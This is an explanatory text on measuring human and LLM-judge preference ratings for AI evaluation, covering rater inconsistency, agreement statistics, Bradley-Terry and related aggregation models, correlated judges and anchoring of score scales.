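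The three remaining PluriHarms pairs are a better test because their prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Ratings were much steadier for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, where 89% of people gave ratings within 15 points of each other. Wording affected some harm ratings, although a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may have seen real differences between them.

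Some people in PRISM also rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no preference and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. These shares don't show how common either problem is, because the sample included only inconsistent ratings. The researchers also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in the "no preference" group.

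They are mainly concerned with political, moral and other value-laden questions, and do not claim that most preference data are like this. Many comparisons, especially between answers of clearly different quality, probably reflect stable preferences. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn.

### What happens when evaluators remove inconsistent raters

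To see whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores.

The random sets contain as many prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores for unrelated prompts.

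According to the paper's summary, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the difference in mean rating between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore move the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points.

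The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled each prompt by majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. The label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Removing the inconsistent raters alone changed 11.3% of the labels, which is still a lot for a safety filter.

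It's also doubtful that the ratio measures inconsistency. The prompts within a theme differ, and PluriHarms includes both mild and severe ones by design. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a worried question to a dangerous request. A rater who gives all five a 95 gets a low ratio, while one who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of severity gets a high one. The second rater may simply be drawing finer distinctions.

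Removing raters can change whose opinions the ratings represent. Li, Mire and colleagues found that raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to see less harm, while those with more experience of online toxicity saw more. A filter that removes lenient raters could therefore remove more of some groups than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign of this, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. But a filtered panel can keep the same mix of ages, genders and politics and still be stricter. In PluriHarms, the main traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, so matching the panel on those traits does little to preserve its opinions.

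Evaluators can reduce this risk by removing raters only for failures unrelated to their opinions, such as preferring one of two identical answers or reversing clear verdicts. Evaluators who filter more strictly should publish the reference with and without the filter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Raters sometimes agree by chance, so the raw percentage of agreement can make them look more reliable than they are. Suppose two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items, independently of each other and of what the items contain. Both say "yes" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "no" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They agree on 82% of items, although their answers carry no information about the items.

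Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Here both are 0.82, so kappa is 0.

Raters who judge carefully can still get a kappa of 0 if nearly all the items should get the same rating. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, which made kappa 0. The pairs may well have been fine, but the check contained too few bad ones to show whether the annotators could spot them. Evaluators should report percentage agreement along with kappa and include some items that annotators should reject.

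A weighted kappa for ordered answers counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so agreement in both datasets was well short of perfect even with little weight on small differences.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with several kinds of scale:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

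where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For numeric ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for random ratings and negative for systematic disagreement. Researchers also use it to check whether a judge agrees with itself. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an alpha of 0.908 when GPT-4o scored each answer five times. As with the LLaMA judge in Tiwari's experiment, such consistency doesn't show that the scores are right. Harvey and colleagues make the same point about people, who may all misread a question in the same way.

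The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in numeric ratings that comes from differences between items:

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error).

V_raters is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V_error is the remaining variance. Suppose one rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation between their scores is 1. But V_items is 1, V_raters is 2 and V_error is 0, so the intraclass correlation is only 1/(1 + 2 + 0) = 1/3. Some versions of the intraclass correlation leave out V_raters, so they ignore differences in strictness.

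Averaging the scores of k raters divides V_raters and V_error by k. This explains why Tiwari reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for the average of nine raters whose individual scores correlated at 0.967. Averaging raises the intraclass correlation much more when raters are less consistent, for example from 0.30 for one rater to 0.79 for an average of nine. An intraclass correlation is hard to interpret unless the researchers say whether it is for a single rater or an average.

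### The reliability ceiling

Unstable human ratings limit how well any judge can appear to perform. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in quality. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, explain that at a reliability of 0.7, the other 30% of the variance is measurement error.

Write a human score as H = T + e, where T is the stable part and e is random error unrelated to T. A perfect judge gives exactly T. Its correlation with the human scores is

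Cov(T, T + e) / (SD(T) × SD(H)) = Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(H)) = SD(T) / SD(H) = √reliability.

If the human scores have a reliability of 0.49, a perfect judge correlates with them at only 0.7. A judge that correlates with the true scores, T, at 0.8 would correlate with the human scores at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Two raters who each have a reliability of 0.49 correlate with each other at 0.49, because both make errors. A judge can therefore correlate with a rater more strongly than two raters correlate with each other. The derivation also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If people and the judge all favour long answers, that shared bias becomes part of the true score T and raises the judge's correlation with the ratings.

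A similar limit applies to choices. Suppose 70% of raters prefer B, and a judge picks B with probability q. It agrees with a randomly chosen rater with probability

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response B to response A. A judge can agree with a randomly chosen rater at most 70% of the time, which it does by always picking B. A judge that picks B at random 70% of the time agrees with a random rater just 58% of the time, which is also how often two random raters agree. The 70% ceiling applies only to agreement with individual raters, since a judge that always picks B agrees with the majority label every time.

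The same pattern appears in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people and language models compared research ideas, with ties allowed. People gave exactly the same verdict as one another 44.0% of the time, while two language models matched people 63.7% and 65.0% of the time. These figures don't establish that the models predict people's preferences better than other people do, because most of the disagreement involved ties and the human figure has a confidence interval from 30% to 58%.

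Low agreement with people may also be due more to the task than to the judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared people and language models on 14 text-labelling studies. In the seven studies where people agreed more with each other, the human average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the human average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models' lower scores in the second group look much less like failures when compared with the human average, which is why tests of whether a judge can replace a person use a human baseline.

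Raters' choices can split 70/30 between B and A for two reasons, and the only way to distinguish them is to ask the same raters again. If 70% of raters always prefer B and 30% always prefer A, everyone repeats their answer, and a judge that knows who the rater is could predict every choice. If each rater picks B 70% of the time, only 58% of repeated choices match, and knowing who the rater is doesn't help the judge.

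The repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give a rough estimate of how consistent real users are. Leaving ties aside, someone who picks their favoured answer with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 68.0% match rate corresponds to p = 0.8, so even a judge that always picked the answer each user tends to favour would predict at most about 80% of single choices. For the "much better" pairs, the ceiling is about 85%, and the paper's own reward model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly. But that ceiling is based on only 46 repeats and could be anywhere from roughly 72% to 92%, so the model may have a lot of room to improve or almost none.

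## Combining many judgements into one reference

Suppose ten people compare two answers, and six prefer B while four prefer A. The majority label is "B". The soft label is 0.6, the share who chose B, so it keeps the size of the split. With two options, the mean equals the soft label if B counts as 1 and A as 0.

With ratings, the mean and the soft label differ. If six people rate an answer 4 out of 5 and four rate it 1, the most common rating is 4 and the mean is 2.8. Eight 3s and two 2s also average 2.8, so the mean doesn't show that the first group is deeply divided and the second nearly agrees. The first group's soft label, 60% for "4" and 40% for "1", preserves the division, and anyone can still calculate the mean from it.

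A soft label should be reported with the number of raters. If six out of ten raters prefer B, the share of the population that prefers B could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so most people could prefer A. If 600 out of 1,000 prefer B, the range is about 57% to 63%.

### Strict and lenient raters

An answer's average score also depends on which raters scored it. Suppose a strict rater gives answer A a 2 and answer B a 3, while a lenient rater gives B a 5 and C a 4. The raw averages are 2 for A, 4 for B and 4 for C, so C looks as good as B. But the lenient rater scored B, the only answer they both rated, two points higher than the strict rater did. Subtracting two points from the lenient rater's scores changes the averages to 2 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C.

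The statistical model behind this correction is

rating = quality of the output + leniency of the rater + error,

and evaluators estimate all the qualities and leniencies together. They need far more overlap than one shared answer, or a single odd rating will distort everything else. A common shortcut is to subtract each rater's own average from that rater's scores. This works if raters receive outputs at random, but if one rater happens to get the better answers, the shortcut removes a real difference in quality. Dividing by the spread of each rater's scores also corrects for people who use mostly 1s and 5s. Neither correction helps if a rater's standards drift, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn that even a trained person's scale can change substantially from one day to another.

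### Estimating labels and error rates together

Raters who assign categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", can differ in accuracy as well as strictness. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without an answer key. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) explains that the method treats each item's true label as unknown and infers it with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with the vote shares as a guess at the labels, estimates from them how often each rater errs, and uses those error rates to revise the labels. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

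Say the current estimates are that Ann is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cal 60% of the time, and that half of all comments are toxic. Ann labels a comment "toxic" and the other two label it "not toxic". The odds that it is toxic are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4,

or a probability of 80%, so Ann outweighs the majority. In the next round, this comment counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of a mistake for Ann, and the reverse for Ben and Cal. The full method estimates separate error rates for toxic and harmless comments, because some raters overuse a label and others overlook it.

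Dawid-Skene suits questions that have a right answer. With preferences, it treats a minority view as an error. If every rater is right 60% of the time, a 6-to-4 vote gives odds of 1.5² = 2.25, or a 69% probability that the majority label is the true one. A 60-to-40 vote gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or a probability of 99.97%, even though 40% of raters still disagree. The soft label, which is the share of raters who chose the majority label, is 0.6 in both cases. It is the better reference if the minority's votes reflect real preferences.

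### The Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise preferences need a different method, because the evaluator usually wants scores for many outputs and each vote concerns only two. The Bradley-Terry model gives output i a latent score s_i and sets the chance that i beats j to

p_ij = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)).

Rearranging this shows that the gap s_i − s_j is the natural logarithm of the odds, p_ij / (1 − p_ij). A gap of 0 means i and j are equally likely to win, and a gap of 1 means i wins about 73% of the time.

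To fit the scores, one looks for the values that make the observed votes most likely. If i beat j in w_ij votes and lost in w_ji, and the votes are independent, those votes have a probability proportional to p_ij^(w_ij) × (1 − p_ij)^(w_ji). Multiplying over all pairs and taking logarithms gives the log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σ [w_ij ln p_ij + w_ji ln(1 − p_ij)].

Raising s_i slightly increases ℓ at a rate of 1 − p_ij for each win over j and lowers it at a rate of p_ij for each loss. At the maximum these effects cancel, which happens when

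Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij p_ij,

where n_ij is the number of votes on the pair. In other words, the best scores predict exactly as many wins for each output as it actually had.

Take three answers with ten votes per pair. A beats B 8 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 9 times. A therefore has 17 wins, B has 9 and C has 4. Solving the equations gives these results:

| Pair | Observed share | Fitted gap | Predicted share |
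|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 1.38 | 79.8% |
| B over C | 70% | 0.84 | 69.8% |
| A over C | 90% | 2.22 | 90.2% |

The prediction can't be perfect because two score gaps have to match three vote shares. As with reward model scores, only the gaps have meaning. Under the model, the odds for A over C equal the odds for A over B times the odds for B over C. The votes give odds of 4 for A over B and 2.33 for B over C, which imply 9.33 for A over C, but the observed odds are 9. The fit spreads this small mismatch over all three pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that scores can reproduce the vote shares exactly only if each output can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two outputs' numbers.

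The scores can be imprecise even when the fit is good. With 30 votes, the approximate 95% interval for the gap between A and B runs from 0.1 to 2.7. For B and C it runs from −0.4 to 2.0, so we can't tell from these votes whether B is better than C.

Counting wins would have given the same order with less work, but Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point out that counts don't capture the size of the differences and are hard to interpret when raters skip some pairs. An output can win often just because it was compared with weak ones, and the fitted scores take this into account. Fitting them only requires that the votes link all the outputs, directly or through others.

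A large set of texts can be scored by comparing only a small share of the possible pairs. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used existing votes by online workers on which of two campaign advertisements was more negative. The votes covered 9,489 pairs drawn from 935 advertisements, about 2% of all possible pairs, and were enough to fit a score for every advertisement. The paper then used such scores as a reference for language models that rated the same texts from 1 to 9. One Llama model gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, a pattern that did not match the human scores.

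If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, however, its best-fitting score would be infinite, because every increase in the score would make the data more likely. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk add a prior, a mild initial assumption that keeps the estimates reasonable when there are few raters. They also advise comparing outputs of similar quality, since unanimous agreement on a pair shows which output is better but hardly anything about how much better it is.

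### Ties and the normal version

The basic model has no place for a tie. *TODO* (2024) warns that training on data with ties therefore either loses the tied pairs or learns wrong preferences from them. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson added a parameter ν for how readily raters declare a tie:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / D

P(tie) = ν e^((s_i + s_j)/2) / D

D = e^(s_i) + e^(s_j) + ν e^((s_i + s_j)/2).

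With ν = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With ν = 1, raters call a tie a third of the time when two outputs are equally good, and 23% of the time when they are as far apart as A and C. A tie is therefore evidence that two outputs are close in quality.

A popular shortcut is to count each tie as half a win for both sides. If ten raters choose A five times, B once and "tie" four times, the shortcut gives 7 to 3, a gap of log(7/3) = 0.85. Davidson's model accounts for the ties separately and gives a gap of log(5/1) = 1.61. The shortcut usually doesn't change the ranking, so the choice of method matters mainly when ties are common and someone needs the gaps or a forecast of how many raters will call a tie. Using one value of ν for everyone is also a simplification, since people differ in how readily they call a tie, as the experts in the painting study did.

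Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend leaving out the tie option because models with ties need more data. This makes sense for image quality, where a small visible difference usually exists and a guess may reflect it. It is riskier for chatbot answers, which can be equally helpful in different ways.

Thurstone's older model assumes that the quality a person perceives varies from one judgement to the next, following a normal distribution around the output's score. If both outputs vary independently with standard deviation d, then

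P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / (d√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The two models nearly coincide for ordinary votes, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the choice a matter of preference. They differ on rare upsets. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that C will beat A in 1.2% of votes, while Thurstone's predicts 0.5%. This could matter to someone estimating how often users will prefer a supposedly much worse answer, and hardly to anyone else.

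### Where one score per output fails

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose there are three equal groups of voters, and one ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50/50 split for every pair, although the actual splits are 67/33.

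One person's choices can also contain cycles, as in the painting study. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons, for example accuracy in one and tone in another.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when no scores match the data, the fit returns the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the vote shares, giving more weight to pairs that raters compared more often. Changing only the number of votes per pair can therefore make the model contradict the majority. Suppose the three groups vote 300 times on A against B and 30 times on each of the other pairs, with the same 67/33 splits. The fitted order is then A, C, B, and the model predicts that B beats C only 43% of the time, although two-thirds of the voters prefer B. Comparing predicted and observed shares, as in the earlier example with A, B and C, would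 reveal the problem.

Vote shares can also fail to reveal hidden groups. If half the voters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that a single pairwise vote per person can't identify such groups, no matter how many people vote. Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can identify them. In this example, A and C would each get half the votes and B none, whereas random choices would give each answer a third. The general proof assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the answers vary enough in all of them. Many varied pairwise votes from each person would also work, but the number required grows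 with the number of features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated users of three personality types, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Their method uses the EM algorithm to sort users into groups and trains a model for each. With three-way choices, its accuracy in predicting preferences was 58.4% for each of the two opposed groups, up from 51.5% and 55.0% with pairwise choices. Accuracy for the third group fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models given the true group labels and more data reached 71% to 77%, well above these results, even though three-way choices can identify the groups in principle.

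Asking the same raters again can separate lasting differences between people from wavering. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) measures the lasting differences by taking how often two people disagree and subtracting how often one person disagrees with their own earlier vote. When votes split 70/30, two randomly chosen raters disagree 42% of the time. If raters contradict themselves 21% of the time, half of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. The other half could be wavering or hidden ties, which an option to abstain would separate. The calculation assumes that raters don't just repeat an answer they remember. In the paper's simulations, only repeats and abstentions together reliably showed whether to average the disagreement away, serve groups separately or ask a better question.

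### What a pooled score measures

When evaluators fit a Bradley-Terry model to pooled votes from a mixed population, it orders outputs by their average chance of beating the others, provided raters compare all pairs equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their result covers any "hidden context", meaning information that affects the votes but that the model doesn't receive, such as who the rater was or which instructions they had. This ordering is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

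The Borda count can rank one answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60 people rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the vote against both B and C, for an average of 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B comes first. Without C, A would win. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the evaluator included.

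B may still be the better choice for a chatbot that serves everyone, because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. But the rule rewards dishonesty. If the 60 people claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win.

A more serious limitation is that comparisons don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are wealthy and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users gain 10 points from the information and 80% lose 1 point. Including it is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but it loses the vote 80 to 20. If the gain were only 2 points, the average would be −0.4, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can rank answers by average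 benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Evaluators can at least detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a mean and a variance for each answer instead of a single score, using a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The answers explained 89% of the variation in fitted scores for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% for the two combined. A drop like that suggests that raters used different criteria.

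### Estimating quality and judge reliability together

The Bradley-Terry model treats every vote as equally informative, which is a poor assumption when some judges choose almost at random. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a discrimination parameter γ_k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ_k(s_i − s_j)).

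When two outputs' scores differ by 1, a judge with γ = 3.5 picks the better output 97% of the time, while one with γ = 0.05 picks it 51% of the time. Doubling every γ and halving every score would leave all predictions unchanged, so Xu and colleagues fix the sum of the scores at 0 and the product of the γs at 1. They then find the scores and γs that make the full set of votes most likely.

The method needs no answer key because it compares each judge's choices with the ranking estimated from all the votes. A judge whose choices fit that ranking gets a high γ and more influence on it. The method resembles Dawid-Skene but estimates each judge's sensitivity to differences in quality instead of error rates. Xu and colleagues suggest using it for panels of human experts too.

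They applied the method to votes by ten language models on 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from human votes at 0.9955, compared with 0.9699 when all judges counted equally. The method also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003 points, with intervals of about 0.2 points on either side. Ties counted as half a win for each side, and leaving them out changed little.

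Weighting helps more when most judges are weak. In a panel of two strong and six weaker judges, it raised the rank correlation with a reference from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference was the weighted method's own result on the full set of votes, so the test shows that a few judges can reproduce the large panel's ranking. It doesn't show that the ranking matches human preferences. In simulations with unequal judges, the ordinary model's confidence intervals shrank around the wrong values as votes accumulated, so they contained the true scores less and less often.

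Xu and colleagues stress that γ measures how well a judge discriminates along the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct. Suppose four of five judges favour longer answers and the fifth, like users, favours accurate ones. If length and accuracy are unrelated, the fitted scores will mostly measure length. The four biased judges will get high γs and the fifth a γ near zero. More votes from the same judges would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

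This failure is likely with language models. Like Dawid-Skene, the method assumes that judges err independently once their reliability is taken into account. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* gives reasons to doubt this, because language models share training data, designs and prompts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes the same objection to treating a consensus of such judges as strong evidence. Under a standard formula, n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones if every two judges' errors have a correlation of r. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.

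Newer methods try to model the overlap. *CARE* (2026) includes shared factors, such as a preference for wordy or formal answers, that push all the judges in the same direction. *JABER* (2026) estimates the chance that a label is correct and the chance that the judges share a bias, and updates both as more judgements arrive. Such methods can find a pattern the judges share, but if every judge favours long answers, evaluators can't tell from the judges' votes alone whether length is a bias or part of what people want. To find out, they need human votes, especially on pairs where the longer answer is less accurate.

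## Fixing the zero and unit of the scale

A Bradley-Terry fit can show that answer A is better than answer B, but not whether either is good enough to release. In the earlier example with 30 votes, A scored 1.38 above B, and B scored 0.84 above C, but adding the same number to every score would not change any prediction. The same is true of reward models.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) follows the common convention of making the scores add up to zero. A, B and C then score 1.20, −0.18 and −1.02. Adding 100 to each score gives 101.20, 99.82 and 98.98, and the model still predicts that A beats B in 79.8% of votes. All three answers could be excellent or all three useless, and more votes wouldn't show which. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that a rater who compares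 two answers cannot report that both are bad.

With this convention, zero is the average score of the answers in the collection. If the evaluator removes C, A's score falls from 1.20 to 0.69, even though people's judgments of A have not changed.

The problem is worse for reward models because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, their training data compare only answers to the same prompt. If you added 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracted 3 from every score for another, the scores would fit the training data just as well. So when two answers respond to different prompts, the one with the higher score isn't necessarily better.

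Some decisions, such as picking the best few items from a large pool, don't need a zero, because raising every score equally doesn't change which items are best. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies this task and warns that an algorithm that simply tries to reduce uncertainty will ask for too many ratings, because ratings, unlike comparisons, reveal the pool's average quality, which the task doesn't require. But a developer with a release threshold needs to know the average quality, so comparisons alone aren't enough.

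The unit is also a problem. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every choice is equally noisy, so a gap of 1 always means that 73% prefer the better answer. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise q differ between prompts:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)/q),

where r is the quality of an answer. A quality gap of 1 with noise of 1 gives 73%, and so does a gap of 3 with noise of 3. If a vague prompt makes people choose erratically, the fitted gap shrinks even when the difference in quality is just as large.

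Information about how much better one answer is than another can fix the unit, but only under a condition that Khorasani and colleagues work out. Suppose an evaluator knew the odds that a person finds A better than B by more than one point, and likewise for B over C and A over C. The logarithms of these odds are (g_AB − 1)/q, (g_BC − 1)/q and (g_AC − 1)/q, where g is the true gap between two answers and q is the noise level. Since g_AB + g_BC = g_AC, adding the first two and subtracting the third gives −1/q, from which the evaluator can calculate q. If the margin for A over C were two points instead of one, the result would be 0 for any q, and the unit would stay unknown.

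Labels such as "slightly better" don't supply these odds. Most prompts in the data that Khorasani and colleagues used have only one distinct pair of answers, and a single pair can't fix the unit. Evaluators usually also need some information about individual outputs.

### Anchoring on agreed ratings

Zhao and colleagues took this information from the ratings in their painting study. For each of the 15 combinations of category and quality, they looked for two paintings at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4 on which the experts disagreed least. This gave them three to six anchors per combination. They left out levels 1 and 5 to avoid distortions at the ends of the scale. They then converted each latent score q from the comparisons into a score from 1 to 5:

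score = 1 + 4σ(aq + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The parameter a sets the unit and b sets the zero. Because σ lies between 0 and 1, no painting can score below 1 or above 5. Zhao and colleagues fitted one value of a and one of b to the anchors from all 15 combinations.

Suppose raters agree that answer A deserves 4.5 and answer C deserves 2.0. A is 87.5% of the way from 1 to 5, so aq + b equals ln(0.875/0.125) = 1.95 for A. C is 25% of the way, so aq + b equals ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10 for C. The difference is 3.04 over a latent gap of 2.22, so a = 1.37. B is 0.84 above C on the latent scale, so aq + b is −1.10 + 1.37 × 0.84 = 0.05 for B, and its score is 1 + 4 × 0.513 = 3.05. A straight line between A and C would give B a score of 2.95.

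Different anchors would give different scores from the same votes:

| Answer | Latent score | Anchors: A = 4.5, C = 2.0 | Anchors: A = 3.0, C = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| B | −0.18 | 3.05 | 1.92 |
| C | −1.02 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

A developer who releases only answers that score above 4 would release A with the higher anchors and nothing with the lower ones. Even if both anchors are exactly right, B's 3.05 is a rough estimate, because thirty votes were too few to tell whether B is better than C.

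Zhao and colleagues also used the anchors while estimating the latent scores. They ran Elo over all the comparisons 150 times and, after each pass, moved every anchor 15% of the way back towards its agreed level. As a check, they fitted Davidson's version of the Bradley-Terry model with a penalty for anchor scores that differed from their agreed levels.

The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale with anchors and 0.282 points without them. A standard statistical test showed a significant difference between the two methods' score distributions in none of the 15 combinations with anchors, but in seven combinations without them. The rankings were almost identical either way, with correlations above 0.99, so the anchors affected the level of the scores but hardly changed their order.

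This is good evidence that the choice of ranking method matters little once the anchors are in place. It is weaker evidence that the levels are right, because both methods use the same anchors and curve, so a bad anchor would shift both. The size of the improvement also depends on the settings. When Zhao and colleagues placed neighbouring anchor levels 1,200 Elo points apart and fitted a separate curve for each combination, the difference was 0.241, not much better than without anchors. They chose 400 points and a shared curve after checking how well the methods agreed. Reassuringly, the final scores average 2.95, close to the 3.06 average of the experts' original ratings.

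Too few anchors can distort the scale without affecting the ranking, so an evaluator who checks only the ranking can miss the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to score paintings, using scores derived from its own comparisons. When they cut the number of score anchors from ten to five, the rank correlation with the expert scores stayed at about 0.70, but the linear correlation fell from 0.695 to 0.565.

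The shared curve also assumes that a 4 for a landscape means the same as a 4 for a figure painting. Each category had its own panel and scoring guide. A panel's five experts can agree closely and still be stricter than another panel, and choosing anchors with low disagreement doesn't prevent this. No expert rated paintings from two categories, so the data can't show whether the panels used the same standard.

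### Using two quality thresholds

People may disagree much more about one answer than about another, so Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, estimate both a mean score r and a spread s for each answer. They assume that opinions of an answer follow a normal distribution. As in Thurstone's model, the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

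Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

Multiplying every mean and spread by the same number changes no prediction, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the spreads are. For example, about 76% prefer answer 1 whether the means are 1 and 0 with both spreads at 1, or 10 and 0 with both spreads at 10.

Fang and colleagues prove that two quality thresholds are enough to determine both values. Raters judge each answer on its own and report whether it exceeds a lower threshold τ₁, such as "acceptable", and a higher one τ₂, such as "good". The share who place it above a threshold τ is Φ((r − τ)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the two shares, then

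s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

On a scale with "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1, an answer that 84% of judgements place above 0 and 50% place above 1 has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and spread are both 1. If 60% of judgements place a second answer above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its mean is also 1, but its spread is about 4. Comparing only the means would treat the two answers as equal, although 40% of judgements rate the second as unacceptable and only 16% rate the first that way.

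One threshold wouldn't be enough. If all we know is that 84% of judgements are above 0, the mean and spread could both be 1 or both be 5.

The calculation is sensitive to sampling error. If 60% of judgements instead of 50% placed the first answer above 1, its estimated mean and spread would both rise from 1 to 1.34. With 100 raters, chance can produce an error of nearly ten percentage points. If every rater calls an answer good, the formula gives no result. Fang and colleagues reduce these problems by training one model on the labels for all the answers, instead of solving the equations for each answer separately.

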